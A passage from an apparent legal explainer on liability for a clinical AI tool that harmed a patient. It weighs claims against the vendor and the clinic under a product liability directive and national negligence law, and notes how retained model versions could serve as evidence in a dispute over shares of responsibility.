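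The patient could therefore recover full compensation from the vendor, even though the clinic's data contributed to the harm. The directive lets the vendor seek a share from other companies that are liable as manufacturers or suppliers, but if the clinic is neither, the vendor would have to rely on its contract with the clinic or on national law. The patient could also sue the clinic for negligence under national law, for example because the doctor should have checked the patient's kidney function without a reminder.

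If the vendor and the clinic then disputed their shares of responsibility, comparing the four models would provide the best evidence. One of those models is the old base trained on the new replies, and only the vendor could still train it once the old base had been retired.
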